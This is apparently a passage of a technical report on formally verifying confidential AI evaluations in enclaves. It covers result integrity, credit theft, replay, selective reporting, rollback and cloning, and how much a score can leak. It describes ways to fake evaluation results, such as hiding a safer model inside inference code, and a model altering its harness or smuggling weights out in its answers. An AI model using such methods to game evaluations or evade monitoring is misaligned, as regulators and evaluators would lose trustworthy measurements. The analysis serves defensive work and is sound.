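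The security goal in their first case study is close to result integrity. A user sends inputs one at a time to a program in a remote enclave. With every output, the enclave reports the whole list of inputs and outputs so far, and the user compares it with their own list. The tool proved in five seconds that whenever the user accepts a list, the enclave has already recorded the same one.

The tool then found an attack on each of two weakened versions of the report. If the report covers only a session identifier with the latest input and output, the user can accept the second exchange of a session without having made the first. If it covers only a counter, the user can accept the first exchange from one session and the second from another.

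Both attacks apply to evaluations that return a signed answer to each question. In the first, the model has received an earlier question that E doesn't know about, which can change its answer. In the second, the two sessions can hold different models if the report doesn't cover the weights, so D could answer the dangerous questions with a safe model and the difficult ones with a capable model. The example protocol avoids both attacks because it signs everything once, at the end. A long evaluation that publishes interim results should sign the full list of questions and answers so far each time.

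### What counts as the harness

A proof treats the harness h as a single value, but a real harness has many parts, and the signature covers only those that someone has included in h.

| Part | Where it might be | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the submissions and starts the run | Measured image | c |
| Scoring code | E's upload | com_h |
| Sampling settings | Measured image, E's upload or an option set at launch | c, com_h or nothing |
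| System prompt | E's upload or the developer's model files | com_h or com_m |
| Judge model that grades answers | E's upload or an outside service | com_h or nothing |
| Tokenizer and inference code | The developer's model files | com_m, if m includes them |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an enclave whose measurement includes the inference software, the model weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and security settings. An outside verifier compares the measured values with a public list of approved hashes, which the funding agency signed when it adopted its policy, so the agency cannot change the rubric without detection after seeing the applications. In a confidential evaluation, this approach would suit the public parts of the harness. Secret parts need commitments, because anyone could check a guess about their contents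 against a published hash.

Sampling settings decide how randomly a model picks its words. For the MMLU test, Schnabl and colleagues set the temperature to 0.25 and told the model to answer with a single letter. The same compressed model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent on three machine configurations, with 500 prompts on each. They attribute the smaller differences of this kind to random sampling. So even when the signature covers every setting, `eval(m, h, t)` does not have a single value, although the symbolic model assumes it does. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, that a signed record shows that an output belongs to a given attested state but not that the model would produce it again.

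If a test set is too large for protected memory, the harness reads it from a disk that the cloud operator controls, and the operator can change a question after the enclave has hashed the file. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. The hash doesn't depend on the order of the records, so random sampling doesn't change it. The evidence for an evaluation covers the model, the tokenizer, the test dataset and the metric.

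Chantasantitam and colleagues also verified their attestation protocol in Tamarin, against a prover who tries to obtain false evidence. The prover's untrusted host saves the inputs to disk, and they don't aim to hide test items from it, so their setting differs from an evaluation in which two parties keep secrets from each other.

For judge models, the closest design is that of Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Their enclave runs a language model on private data, and a second model, the monitor, checks each output for leaks. The enclave signs a chain of hashes, each with a nonce from the verifier:

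```
model:     hash(weights)
input:     hash(private input)
output:    hash(system prompt, signed input, signed model, output)
verdict:   hash(monitor, signed output, verdict)
```

Each link includes the earlier ones, so nobody can attach the monitor's verdict to a different output, or the output to a different model. A judge in an evaluation could use the same format. A signed verdict can still be wrong. In the paper's tests, the monitor caught between 75 and 98 per cent of real leaks, depending on the task and the model.

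In the main text, the first two signatures have the same form, a hash and a nonce. A dishonest party could therefore upload a model's weights as its private input and present the signature as proof that this model ran. The appendix fixes this by adding a label such as "InputAtt" to each kind of signature. Duddu and He also write that the hash of a private value reveals nothing about it, which is true only if nobody can guess the value.

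A measurement describes software as it was when loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the run would halt. But they warn that an administrator with a remote login could change the code after the enclave has sent its signed hash. A model with that access could do the same. For the run to halt, the agreed program would need code that makes the enclave keep measuring itself.

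### The limits of the 2026 pilot

Trask and colleagues report three limits of their pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each affects a different part of E's claim.

The first problem is that the committed model m may not be the one that produces the score. AVERI accepted some inference code that it could not inspect, because replacing Google's proprietary components with open-source ones was too much work for the project. Suppose D submits its product's weights along with inference code that ignores them and answers with a second, safer model hidden in the code. The commitment still opens to the product's weights, although the hidden model produced the score. No verifier will detect this, because `eval(m, h, t)` uses m by definition. Including the inference code in m would let D prove later which code it ran, but someone would still have to read that code.

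In the pilot, the weights also entered the enclave after it had started, so a measurement of the software image alone would not identify them. Trask and colleagues do not say that the result included a commitment to the weights.

The second limit is that outsiders cannot confirm that c belongs to the published source code of the enclave's operating system. Each build uses a private signing key, so they cannot rebuild the exact image. Google does publish the operating system's expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process.

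An attestable build, which runs inside an enclave like the trusted builder in *Attestable Audit*, might help here. As *Kettle* explains, the verifier checks the signed evidence instead of repeating the build, so a secret input is less of an obstacle. This requires more trust in the hardware and in the software that runs the build. In an evaluation of a Google model, it would also matter who operates the build enclave and who verifies its reports.

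The third limit, that Google's services sign and verify the attestation report, concerns `BreakP(P)`. If that event includes misuse of those services, E's claim can hold even when the score is false and the developer's own company has vouched for it.

AVERI's staff graded the answers outside the enclave. The enclave can sign the answers but not the grades, so anyone who reads the final percentage has to trust AVERI's grading.

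### Who gets the blame and who gets the credit

Result integrity links a score to a set of weights. It doesn't establish whose weights they are.

Abadi (1998), in *Two Facets of Authentication*, distinguishes two reasons for wanting to know who sent a message. One is to assign responsibility, as when a file server needs to know whose authority is behind a request to delete a file. The other is to assign credit, as when someone running a contest to factor a large number needs to know who should get the prize.

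A protocol can provide either responsibility or credit for a message without the other. In Abadi's first example, A signs a new public key with its long-term key, then uses the new key to sign messages. An attacker C intercepts the new public key, signs it with its own long-term key and passes it on, then forwards A's messages. C has only made itself liable for the messages if they are requests, but wins A's prize if they are contest entries.

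An evaluation needs to establish both credit and responsibility, since developers want credit for good scores and may want to avoid responsibility for bad ones. The claim that `SubmitW` occurred before every `Ran`, unless `Corrupt(D)` occurred, provides responsibility, and it ensures that an honest D is never held responsible for weights it didn't submit.

That claim doesn't prevent theft of credit. Suppose D encrypted its weights first and signed the ciphertext, without putting its name inside:

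```
D → X:  y, sign(y, skD)      y = aenc((E, s, m, x_m), pk)
```

A dishonest developer D2 that has arranged its own evaluation with E can direct D to the same session, remove D's signature from y and add its own. The enclave then evaluates D's model in D2's name:

```
Corrupt(D2)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
SubmitT(D2, E, s, h, t)
Ran(D2, E, s, m, h, t, r)
```

D2 gets the credit for a model it has never seen. The responsibility claim excuses this trace, because D2 is corrupt. A separate claim is necessary:

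```
If SubmitW(D, E, s, m) and Ran(D2, E2, s2, m, h, t, r) occur,
then D2 = D, unless Corrupt(D) or BreakP(P) occurs.
```

It assumes that m is new and that D has given it to nobody else. The example protocol satisfies it as long as the weights stay secret, because D's name and signature are inside the encryption, where D2 cannot replace them. Abadi recommends a similar repair, putting the sender's name into the message. He also observes that a proof about honest participants may show responsibility but not credit, since honest participants don't try to claim messages they didn't write.

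Even this claim doesn't show that D trained the model. D can download an open model, submit it as its own and receive a correctly signed result. The signed result in the example also omits the names of D and E. They know who took part because their own submissions contain both names, but an outside reader doesn't. If the result is for publication, the enclave should add both names to it.

### From the tested weights to a product

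Users want to know whether the model they are using is the one that passed the test. Schnabl and colleagues provide a separate algorithm for this:

1. A new enclave downloads the audit's attestations from the public log and includes them, with a new public key, in an attestation of its own.
2. The provider uploads the model. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the audit.
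3. A user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt.
4. The enclave runs the model and signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result R. It encrypts the answer and the attestation for the user.

The signed values here include R. But if the audit's own attestation omits R, as in line 17, the second enclave has no signed source for it and can certify a score that someone changed in the log.

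The provider may also deliberately deploy a different model from the one tested. Some enclaves are too small for a full model, so the provider can have a compressed version tested and deploy the original. A third attestation shows that the compressed version was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave, while an uncompressed version scored 58.9 per cent on an ordinary graphics processor. Part of the gap comes from a different context size. A dishonest provider could try to train a model that behaves well only when compressed. Claims about a product should therefore specify which version was tested.

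The example protocol can support the same check with commitments. D uploads m and x_m to the enclave that serves the product, and the enclave recomputes `commit(m, x_m)` and compares it with com_m in the signed result. Users learn that the models match, but they cannot use com_m to test a guess at the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could later show a signed answer to a regulator as evidence of a fault, or that the operator of a self-driving car could prove after an accident that the car had used an audited model. Such evidence identifies the model by its hash and doesn't name a provider, because nobody signs the uploads. To make D responsible for the product, D has to sign a statement that connects the two:

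```
sign(("product", D, name, version, com_m), skD)
```

If the product runs in an enclave, users can check this statement against the model that answers them. If D serves the product from ordinary machines, D could sign the statement but deploy different weights, and no attestation would reveal the substitution.

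## Stating freshness and ruling out replayed or selected results

A signed result can name the right model, harness and test items and still be a year old. Both parties will want it to be "fresh", but people use that word for at least four claims:

| Claim | What supports it | Who must choose that value |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave made the report for this session | nD for D, nE for E | The party that checks the report |
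| The channel key is new | The private key sk | The enclave |
| The result comes from this run | nD or nE, inside s | The party that accepts the result |
| The result is recent in calendar time | A clock | Someone the reader trusts |

Calendar time needs separate treatment, because symbolic verifiers have no clock. The other claims need only one more event:

```
Start(A, n)   recorded by party A when it generates its nonce n,
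              before it sends n
```

Shaikh, Bush and Schneider (2009), in *Specifying authentication using signal events in CSP*, use a similar event to state recentness separately from agreement. D's claim about the report becomes:

```
If SubmitW(D, E, s, m) occurs, then Ready(P, s) occurred earlier,
and Start(D, nD) occurred before Ready(P, s),
unless BreakP(P) occurs.
```

Here nD is D's nonce in s. The order of `Start` and `Ready` has to be part of the claim. Suppose D uses a counter for its nonces. An attacker can guess next week's number, get a genuine report for it today and present the report when D asks:

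```
Ready(P, s)
Start(D, nD)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
```

D and the enclave agree on s, yet the report is older than D's request. *Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) calls this a preplay attack and shows that even injective agreement can hold despite it. A verification tool will also miss the attack if the drafter models the counter as a fresh random value, because no attacker can guess such a value.

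D's nonce shows that the report is new, but a new report can contain an old key. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the enclave generates its key pair when it boots, so the key is as old as the enclave, however recent the nonce. The example protocol promises more:

```
If Ready(P, s) and Ready(P2, s2) occur, and s and s2 contain
the same pk, then they are the same event.
```

This depends on the agreed program, which must generate a new sk for every session. D and E can only read the program and check c.

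E's claim about the result adds a starting point and injectivity to the claim of result integrity:

```
If AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r) occurs, then
Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurred earlier, for an m that opens com_m,
Start(E, nE) occurred before that Ran,
and no other AcceptE matches the same Ran,
unless BreakP(P) occurs.
```

E has to rely on nE here because a dishonest D could repeat an old nD. D's version uses nD because a dishonest E could likewise repeat an old nE. A regulator who reads the published result chose neither nonce, so the regulator can't use them to determine how old the result is.

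### An old result in a second session

To see what injectivity adds, weaken the example in two ways. The enclave signs its result with the long-lived platform key and leaves out s, and both parties reuse their random x values from one session to the next:

```
X → D, E:  result, sign(result, skP)
           result = (c, r, com_m, com_h, com_t)
```

E tests D's model in January and accepts the score. In February E repeats the test to see how much the score varies. An attacker on the network blocks the second run and sends E the signed result from January. The signature is valid, and the commitments match because E's secrets and random values haven't changed. E accepts again:

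```
Ran(D, E, s1, m, h, t, r)
AcceptE(D, E, s1, com_m, h, t, r)
AcceptE(D, E, s2, com_m, h, t, r)
```

E now believes it has two measurements that agree perfectly, when it has one measurement and a copy.

Suppose the drafter's agreement claim doesn't mention the session:

```
If AcceptE occurs with D, E, com_m, h, t and r, then Ran occurred
earlier with D, E, h, t, r and an m that opens com_m.
```

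Both acceptances satisfy this claim because the January run matches each of them, so non-injective agreement holds. Injective agreement fails because there are two acceptances and only one run. If s is among the arguments, non-injective agreement also fails, because no `Ran` has s2.

To fix this, the signed result should include s again, and E should compare it with its current session. E has only just generated the nonce in s2, so no January result can contain it. E must also close the session after accepting a result. Otherwise the attacker can send the February result twice, and E will count it twice. In Tamarin, E's waiting state should therefore be a linear fact, like the enclave's.

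E could instead keep a list of the results it has accepted and reject any repeats. This gives injectivity, as long as checking the list and adding to it are a single step. If E has two servers and both check before either writes, both can accept the same result. But the list doesn't show how old a new result is, so E would accept a result from last year that it had never seen.

Cremers and colleagues give a general reason why a nonce works. They prove that a protocol is injective if every message arrives as its sender sent it, in the intended order, and if the protocol has a loop, meaning a chain of messages that runs from the checking party to each other party and back. A drafter can find the loop by reading the protocol, whereas many tools count events, which takes exponentially more work as the number of runs grows. A loop in the written protocol isn't enough. The weakened protocol still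 has one, from E's nonce to the enclave's result, but the enclave run behind the February acceptance never received the February nonce.

Schnabl and colleagues say that their protocols omit replay prevention and key rotation, which real implementations need. Their audit enclave generates a new key for each run, but neither party sends it a nonce, so an auditor can't tell a new attestation of the key from an old one. The final attestation covers only the hashes of the inputs, so if the auditor repeats the same audit on the same model, an attestation from an earlier run is equally valid. To fix this, a builder could add both parties' nonces to the first attestation, and the public key and the score to the final one.

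### A query that ProVerif has checked

Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues (2023), in *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party*, put several of these requirements into one ProVerif query. Their relying party is a small device, such as an electronic key tag, that must check a phone before trusting it with a door key. The tag can't do public-key cryptography and can talk only to the phone. It generates a nonce c and encrypts c and the phone's identifier for a verification server. The phone forwards this challenge with evidence about its software, and the server sends back an encrypted verdict that contains c. In words, the query is:

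```
Each time the tag accepts a verdict R with nonce c for phone id:
  the tag has started a run with c and id,
  the phone has collected evidence M in reply to a challenge,
  the server has assessed M for c and id,
  R follows from M, and
  id is computed from this phone's keys.
Each acceptance needs its own separate set of these events.
```

The query marks the acceptance and all three earlier events as injective, using ProVerif's `inj-event`. ProVerif found no attack.

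The query has no compromise clause, because Moustafa and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the server or the phone's protected environment. An evaluation can't assume this. The query also leaves the order of the earlier events open. In the key tag protocol the order follows anyway, since nobody can use c before the tag has generated it. A drafter who wants the order in the query itself can nest one correspondence inside another. For E, leaving out the condition that m opens com_m, this gives:

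```
inj-event(AcceptE(D, E, (c, pk, nD, nE), com_m, h, t, r)) ==>
     (inj-event(Ran(D, E, (c, pk, nD, nE), m, h, t, r)) ==>
          inj-event(Start(E, nE)))
  || event(BreakP(P))
```

### Many runs and one published score

A result can be fresh in every sense and still mislead if it is the best of many. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The organisers let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but their affiliation doesn't affect the statistical objection to selective reporting.

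Trask and colleagues cite Meta's 27 variants as a reason to care about trustworthy evaluation. An enclave wouldn't have prevented selective reporting, because Meta could have obtained 27 correctly signed, fresh results and shown only one.

Repeating the test on a single model has a similar effect. Schnabl and colleagues obtained three MMLU scores for their compressed model, and the best is almost two points above the average. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 27 runs will be about 4 points too high on average.

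An honest evaluator has some protection, because the enclave runs nothing without E's submission. E therefore knows how many sessions it has joined. But a dishonest developer that also operates the machine may be able to restore the enclave to the moment before the run. It keeps E's encrypted submission, tries one model after another in the same session, and passes on only the best result:

```
Corrupt(D)
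SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)
Ran(D, E, s, m1, h, t, r1)
Ran(D, E, s, m2, h, t, r2)
AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m2, h, t, r2)
```

Injective agreement holds in this trace. It requires a separate run for every acceptance, but it allows any number of runs that nobody accepts. The specification needs a claim about `Ran` alone:

```
One run per session:
If Ran(D, E, s, m1, h1, t1, r1) occurs at time i
and Ran(D2, E2, s, m2, h2, t2, r2) occurs at time j, then i = j.
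```

A stricter claim covers repeated runs in different sessions:

```
One run per model and test set:
If Ran(D, E, s1, m, h1, t, r1) occurs at time i
and Ran(D2, E2, s2, m, h2, t, r2) occurs at time j, then i = j.
```

The example satisfies the claim about sessions only because its model has no rule for restoring an old state. It fails the stricter claim even without an attacker, because D and E can open a second session.

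Even the stricter claim would have allowed Meta's 27 variants, because they were 27 different models. Changing a single weight makes a new m. To cover variants, the claim has to limit how many times each developer can run any model on a given test set. One run may be too few for a developer with a good reason to test each new version. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

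No protocol can guarantee that every score gets published if an attacker can block any message. To guard against selected results, the parties can instead require a public record of every run, made before the run starts.

### Why a local counter is not enough

An enclave that keeps nothing between sessions, as the statelessness goal of Schnabl and colleagues demands, can't know whether it has tested a model before. To remember, it has to save a record outside its own memory, usually on the operator's disk. According to *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018), an SGX enclave can "seal" data, which means encrypting it so that the operator can neither read nor alter it. But sealing doesn't show whether a file is the latest version. The operator can exploit this:

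1. The enclave saves a sealed file that says "0 runs".
2. It runs the evaluation and saves a new file that says "1 run".
3. The operator restarts the enclave and gives it the first file.
4. The enclave decrypts the file, finds it genuine, and runs the evaluation again.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) concludes that enclaves can't both recover smoothly from crashes and prevent this attack without extra hardware, because they depend on the host they are meant to be secure against.

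One kind of extra hardware is a counter that can only go up. The enclave writes the counter's value into each file, and after a restart it rejects any file whose value is out of date. *Recalling a Witness* (2017) contains a machine-checked proof that one such scheme, Ariadne, never resumes from a stale or forged backup. Ariadne may refuse to resume at all, but for an evaluation that is better than resuming from a bad backup.

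A counter can still fail to detect a second copy of the enclave. If the operator starts two copies from the current file, and both read the counter before either raises it, both will run. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 SGX-based designs and found about 20 per cent open to cloning, including some that use such counters. Keyfort, the design in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), combines a counter check with a rule against starting a second enclave with the same measurement. These checks cover only one machine, so D can take the same model to another machine, whose counter is at zero.

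The verifier checks for these attacks only if the drafter models the saved file in a way that allows them. A counter modelled as a linear fact is assumed to be protected against rollback, as is the enclave's waiting state. Sending the sealed file over the network with `Out` and reading it back with `In` is safer, because the attacker can then supply any earlier version. In *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (2021), Jangid, Chen and colleagues modelled three open-source SGX projects in Tamarin. They found flaws and reported them to the developers, who fixed some.

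### A log entry before the run

A public log that nobody can delete from solves the problem of the second machine. After checking both submissions, the enclave sends the log an entry and waits for a receipt:

```
X → log:  entry, report, sign(entry, sk)
          entry = (D, E, s, com_m, com_h, com_t)
log → X:  sign(("logged", entry), skL)
```

The log records `Logged(entry)` just before it sends the receipt, and it accepts only one entry per session. The claim is then:

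```
If Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurs, then Logged(entry) occurred
earlier for the same D, E and s, with commitments to m, h and t,
unless CorruptLog occurs.
```

`CorruptLog` records that the attacker has the log's signing key skL. If D operates the log, the exception makes the claim useless to E.

Anyone who sees one score from D can now count D's entries in the log. If there are 27, the reader knows to ask about the other 26. D chooses a new x_m for each entry to keep bare hashes out of public view, so the log doesn't show whether two entries concern the same model. Readers can therefore check a limit on entries per developer but not per model. If readers need to count the entries for each test separately, E can add a public label for the test. A developer could also enter under several company names, which only E can prevent.

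The log entry has to come before the run. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes its score and attestation to the log at the end of the run, so an operator who sees a bad score can block both and leave no trace of the audit.

An operator can still restore the enclave to a state saved after the receipt arrived and run the same model again on that receipt, hoping for a better score. To prevent this, the enclave can derive its random sampling choices from the receipt. Every repeat should then give the same score, as long as the hardware computes reproducibly.

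A log alone doesn't reveal copies of an enclave. In *The Forking Way* (2024), researchers cloned an enclave of the blockchain project Ten and fed both copies the same new blocks. Both kept working because each had an up-to-date view of the ledger. The paper recommends giving each enclave a temporary identifier. In the example, two copies made after the report share the same s, so the log's limit of one entry per session blocks the second copy's entry.

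A long evaluation may crash halfway and need a legitimate restart, but a strict limit of one run would then leave D without a score. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes REBOUND, a system that allows authorised rollbacks and lets an enclave prove its whole history of state changes. An evaluation could likewise allow authorised restarts and add a log entry for each one.

### Order without a clock

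The times i and j in a claim are only positions in a trace. Tamarin records events in the order it applies the model's rules, as *PRA-TLS* describes, so a run that follows E's nonce by a minute produces the same trace as one that follows it by a year. For this reason, Cremers and colleagues exclude all properties that involve time from their hierarchy.

E can date the run using its own clock. If E sends nE on Monday morning and accepts the result on Monday evening, the run took place on Monday, because the proof shows that `Ran` occurs between `Start` and `AcceptE`. E can also reject any result that arrives too late. Moustafa and colleagues suggest an optional timeout of this kind for their key tag, but ProVerif did not check it.

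Other readers need a date in the result. If the enclave adds a date d to the signed fields, and the drafter adds d to `Ran` and `AcceptE`, the verifier can prove that the agreed program wrote d and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that d was the actual date. If the enclave takes the time from its host, the operator can set the clock a year ahead and produce a result that will still look new next year. In the model, d should therefore be a value that the attacker supplies.

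A correct date doesn't prevent replay either. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a party who accepts any message from, say, the last hour will accept the same message repeatedly during that hour. E would know that the run was recent, but could still count it twice.

The log can supply a more reliable date than the host. If the log puts the date in its receipt and the enclave includes the receipt in the signed result, the proof shows that the run came after the log issued the receipt. A regulator who accepts only scores from the last 90 days can compare that date with today's. This comparison happens outside the formal model and is only as reliable as the log's clock.

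## Sorting the goals by what a symbolic verifier can express

A symbolic model cannot represent calendar time or several other things that matter to both parties. The table below sorts the goals from the earlier sections, and some new ones, into trace properties, equivalence properties and goals that are neither. For each goal in the third group, the last column gives a method for expressing it.

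| Goal | Group | Reason | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker never derives the weights, harness or test items | Trace | One run in which the attacker learns the value refutes it | |
| A break of the platform after the enclave stops exposes nothing | Trace | It depends on the order of events in one run | |
| D and E send their secrets only to the agreed enclave | Trace | One submission without a matching `Ready` refutes it | |
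| The enclave runs only what D and E submitted, and nobody takes credit for D's model | Trace | One run under the wrong name refutes it | |
| An accepted score comes from a run on the committed inputs | Trace | One acceptance without a matching `Ran` refutes it | |
| The report, key and result are new | Trace | It depends on the order and number of events in one run | |
| Each session has one run, with a log entry before it | Trace | A second run or a missing entry refutes it | |
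| Neither side gets the result before the log has the other's copy | Trace | It depends on the order of events in one run | |
| Nobody can confirm a guess at the weights or test items | Equivalence | The attacker derives no secret in any run | |
| The protocol reveals nothing beyond the permitted output | Equivalence | The leak is a difference between two versions with equal output | |
| The output reveals at most a given number of bits | Not expressible | Symbolic claims are true or false and have no size | Counting the possible outputs |
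| The score is correct for these inputs | Not expressible | `eval` contains no arithmetic | Proof of inference, program verification |
| A repeated run gives about the same score | Not expressible | The model has no probabilities | Probabilistic soundness, measurement |
| Both sides eventually get the result | Not expressible without extra assumptions | The attacker may block every message | Liveness proof that assumes delivery |
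| Timing and memory access reveal nothing | Not expressible | Terms have no duration or address | Information-flow property |
| Message lengths reveal nothing | Not expressible | Terms have no length | Ideal functionality, game-based proof |
| The signatures and encryption are strong enough | Not expressible | The model assumes perfect cryptography | Game-based proof |
| The result is recent in calendar time | Not expressible | The model has no clock | A date from the log |

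The trace group contains goals that Tamarin can express. They may need different wording in ProVerif, since Tamarin's logic is strictly more expressive, as Morio and colleagues explain. ProVerif accepted their translations of 523 of 566 Tamarin claims.

In Tamarin, a claim may not contain any function that appears in an equation, according to the Tamarin Prover manual. The claim of result integrity can therefore mention `commit(m, x_m)`. It could also mention `eval(m, h, t)`, unless the drafter adds an equation such as `eval(m, copy, t) = m` to test for a hostile harness. In that case, the drafter can instead make its value an argument of an event, as `r` is in `Ran`.

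A symbolic tool's proof that two versions of a protocol are equivalent is reliable, but a failed proof doesn't always mean there is an attack. Ideally, two versions would count as equivalent if every run of one had a run of the other that looked the same to the attacker. ProVerif and Tamarin compare the versions step by step and check a condition called diff-equivalence, which is strictly stronger according to *A survey of symbolic methods for establishing equivalence-based properties in cryptographic protocols* (2016). Suppose an enclave publishes two answers in random order, and the versions differ only in which answer belongs to which question. The attacker can't tell the versions apart, but the tool may pair the first answer in one with a different answer in the other and report a difference. According to the Tamarin manual's page on limitations, the equivalence mode is too strict for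 some applications, whereas the trace mode is sound and complete.

*Bridging Theory and Practice* (Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand, 2026) reviews 53 recent studies that used these two tools. It counts 38 occurrences of authentication, 35 of confidentiality, 31 of privacy, 23 of integrity and 7 of accountability. None of these categories covers how much a protocol leaks or whether a computation is correct, probably because the tools can't check either.

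### How much a score reveals

In a symbolic model, the attacker either learns a value or doesn't, and two versions of a protocol either look the same or differ. Suppose a test has 1,000 items that a model can pass or fail, and D and E are considering three kinds of output:

| What the enclave releases | Possible outputs | Most it can carry | Equivalent in 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total score | 1,001 | about 10 bits | less than one |
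| A mark for each item | 2^1,000 | 1,000 bits | about 62 |
| 500 tokens of text per item | 100,000^500,000 | about 8.3 million bits | about 519,000 |

The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A total score can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, which gives log2(1001) = 9.97 bits. In the last row, the model outputs 500,000 tokens and chooses each from a vocabulary of 100,000, which gives about 16.6 bits per token.

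If `eval` has no equations, all three outputs are the same opaque term, and the verifier returns the same verdict for each. For the parties, though, the outputs differ greatly in how much they can leak. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.12 trillion bits. Copying all of them would take at least 135,000 evaluations through the full answers, and more than 100 billion through total scores. If each test item has 50 tokens, the whole test takes up only about 830,000 bits, and the answers from one evaluation could hold ten copies of it.

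A symbolic verifier can still help bound the leak for D and E. It can prove two trace properties, that the enclave signs only results from a fixed list and that the enclave runs at most k times. The parties then calculate the bound by hand. If each run has N possible outcomes, k runs can leak at most k × log2(N) bits. Releasing nothing is also an outcome, so a list of 1,001 scores gives N = 1,002.

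Limiting the number of bits an output reveals does not necessarily limit the harm, because some secrets are very small. An output with N possible values can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try by at most N. This is because the attacker has one best guess for each output, and none of those guesses was more likely beforehand than the best guess without any output. The chance of guessing 70 billion weights is so small that multiplying it by 1,001 makes no practical difference. But if the secret is whether the test covers nerve agents, the attacker may start with an even chance of guessing correctly, and a single bit can reveal the answer. If D's inference code contains a 256-bit key, 1,000 pass/fail marks can carry the whole key more than three times over.

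A thief also doesn't need every bit of the weights. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight takes a quarter of the space, and a thief can train an imitation on the model's answers without copying any weights. But E may receive eight million bits of ordinary answers and learn nothing that D's customers don't already see.

### Whether the score is right

The symbolic model defines r as the term `eval(m, h, t)`. A proof of result integrity therefore shows which inputs the enclave used, not that it calculated the score correctly. If a bug in the harness counts unreadable answers as correct, the real score goes up, but the term and the proof stay the same.

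A score is correct only if the machine carries out the code's arithmetic correctly and the code scores answers as the parties intended. In the example, the parties rely on the enclave's hardware for the arithmetic. To establish that the code scores answers as intended, someone has to read the harness, test it on answers with known marks, or prove that it follows a written scoring rule.

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that the arithmetic was done correctly without relying on the hardware. In *Sable* (2026), the statement being proved consists of a commitment to the weights, the rules for choosing tokens, the prompt, the output and a nonce from the client. The proof covers the calculation that turns the text into token probabilities and the choice of each output token. It doesn't cover the harness, so a wrong scoring rule would go unnoticed.

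Such proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes around 15 minutes to produce one proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 items one after another would take more than ten days.

### Scores that vary between runs

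To account for random sampling, the drafter can add a seed z as a fourth argument, `eval(m, h, t, z)`, and specify how the enclave computes it. *Sable* derives the seed from the client's nonce, the weight commitment, a hash of the prompt and the rules for choosing tokens, so the server can't try several seeds and keep the best answer. The enclave in the example could compute z as `hash(s, com_m, com_h, com_t)`, and the verifier could prove that the enclave used this value.

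Even with a fixed seed, small variations in how the hardware computes the probabilities can change a token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines the probability that an honest run with a given seed produces each token. If that probability is very low, someone may have chosen the token to carry hidden data. Rejecting such tokens also reduces the maximum amount of data that the output can hide. For example, if honest variation leaves a choice of two tokens at one position in a hundred, 500,000 tokens can hide at most 5,000 bits.

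*DiFR* (2025) also replays inference with shared randomness, and its experiments detected even subtle misconfigurations. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model checks them.

A trace property must hold in every run, so it cannot allow a check to fail occasionally. Anchuri and colleagues define soundness in a way that does allow this:

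```
Full (δ, ε)-soundness:
  Draw a model m and a query q at random.
  The attacker sees both and supplies an answer with evidence.
  The probability that the answer is more than δ away from
  m's answer, and the check still accepts it, is at most ε.
```

They also define a weaker version, other-model soundness, in which the attacker may only run some other model honestly and present its answer. This covers a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but not one that makes up an answer.

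In one protocol, the server commits to the value of every neuron in the calculation, and anyone can look up a published commitment to the weights. The client picks a random output neuron and checks its value against the neurons that feed into it. It then moves to one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the check reliably detected when the server had used a very different model. Full soundness for language models remains an open problem, because an attacker can alter text in ways that checking a random path rarely detects.

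This protocol isn't ready for a confidential evaluation. The client sees some of the weights, so E would learn parts of m unless the check also ran inside the enclave. The definition assumes the model is drawn at random, but a dishonest D would choose one that suits it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives exact probabilities of catching a false calculation by sampling. It divides the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks, always checks two and samples three of the other 161. If only one of the 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or 1.9 per cent. An attacker may need only one false chunk, because all the later chunks can be calculated correctly from its false output. With 50 false chunks, the chance of catching at least one rises to 67.5 per cent.

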